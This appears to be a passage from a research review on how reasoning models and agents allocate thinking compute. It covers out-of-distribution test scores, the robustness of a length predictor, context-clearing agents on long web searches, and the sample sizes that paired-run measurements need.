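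De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on general-knowledge questions outside the training sets. The smaller model scored 29.5%, compared with 27.0% when trained with STaR, but the larger one scored 36.4%, compared with 40.2%. Both wrote much less than they did with STaR training. The margins of error overlap, so the larger model's lower score may be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that its shorter reasoning was enough for unfamiliar questions.

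CLEAR tolerates some prediction errors. If the predictor doubles its length estimate for every question, CLEAR compensates and the ranking stays the same. It still beat an equal split when the researchers added random errors to the predictions. But a new kind of task could change the ranking, and the researchers retrained the predictor before applying the method to programming. StreamStop and PORA also train a separate controller for each setting, so there is little evidence that one controller could handle a general agent's varied work.

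### Long projects

Most of these tests end within minutes, with an answer that a program can check. The longest episodes allow 40 steps in ScienceWorld and 20 rounds in PORA's tests. In longer work, much of the computation may go to rereading a growing record of earlier steps. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, trained an agent for long web searches to choose when to save its progress in notes and clear the rest of its context. The agent used between a sixth and a seventh of the input tokens of a standard agent. Its training reward depended on correct answers in a valid format and did not penalize token use, so the saving was a by-product of better organization.

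PORA's paired runs are the most direct way to measure how thinking now affects work much later, but they become impractical as projects get longer. Researchers have to restore the agent's surroundings exactly, which is impossible once it has sent an email or changed a live database. They also need many pairs. PORA had 24 pairs for each memory controller and ten for the final controller for the app tasks, and only two of those ten pairs differed in quality. If each run succeeds half the time and the two runs are independent, the average difference over 24 pairs has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take 800 pairs, or 1,600 completed tasks, and would still give only an average over the sampled situations.
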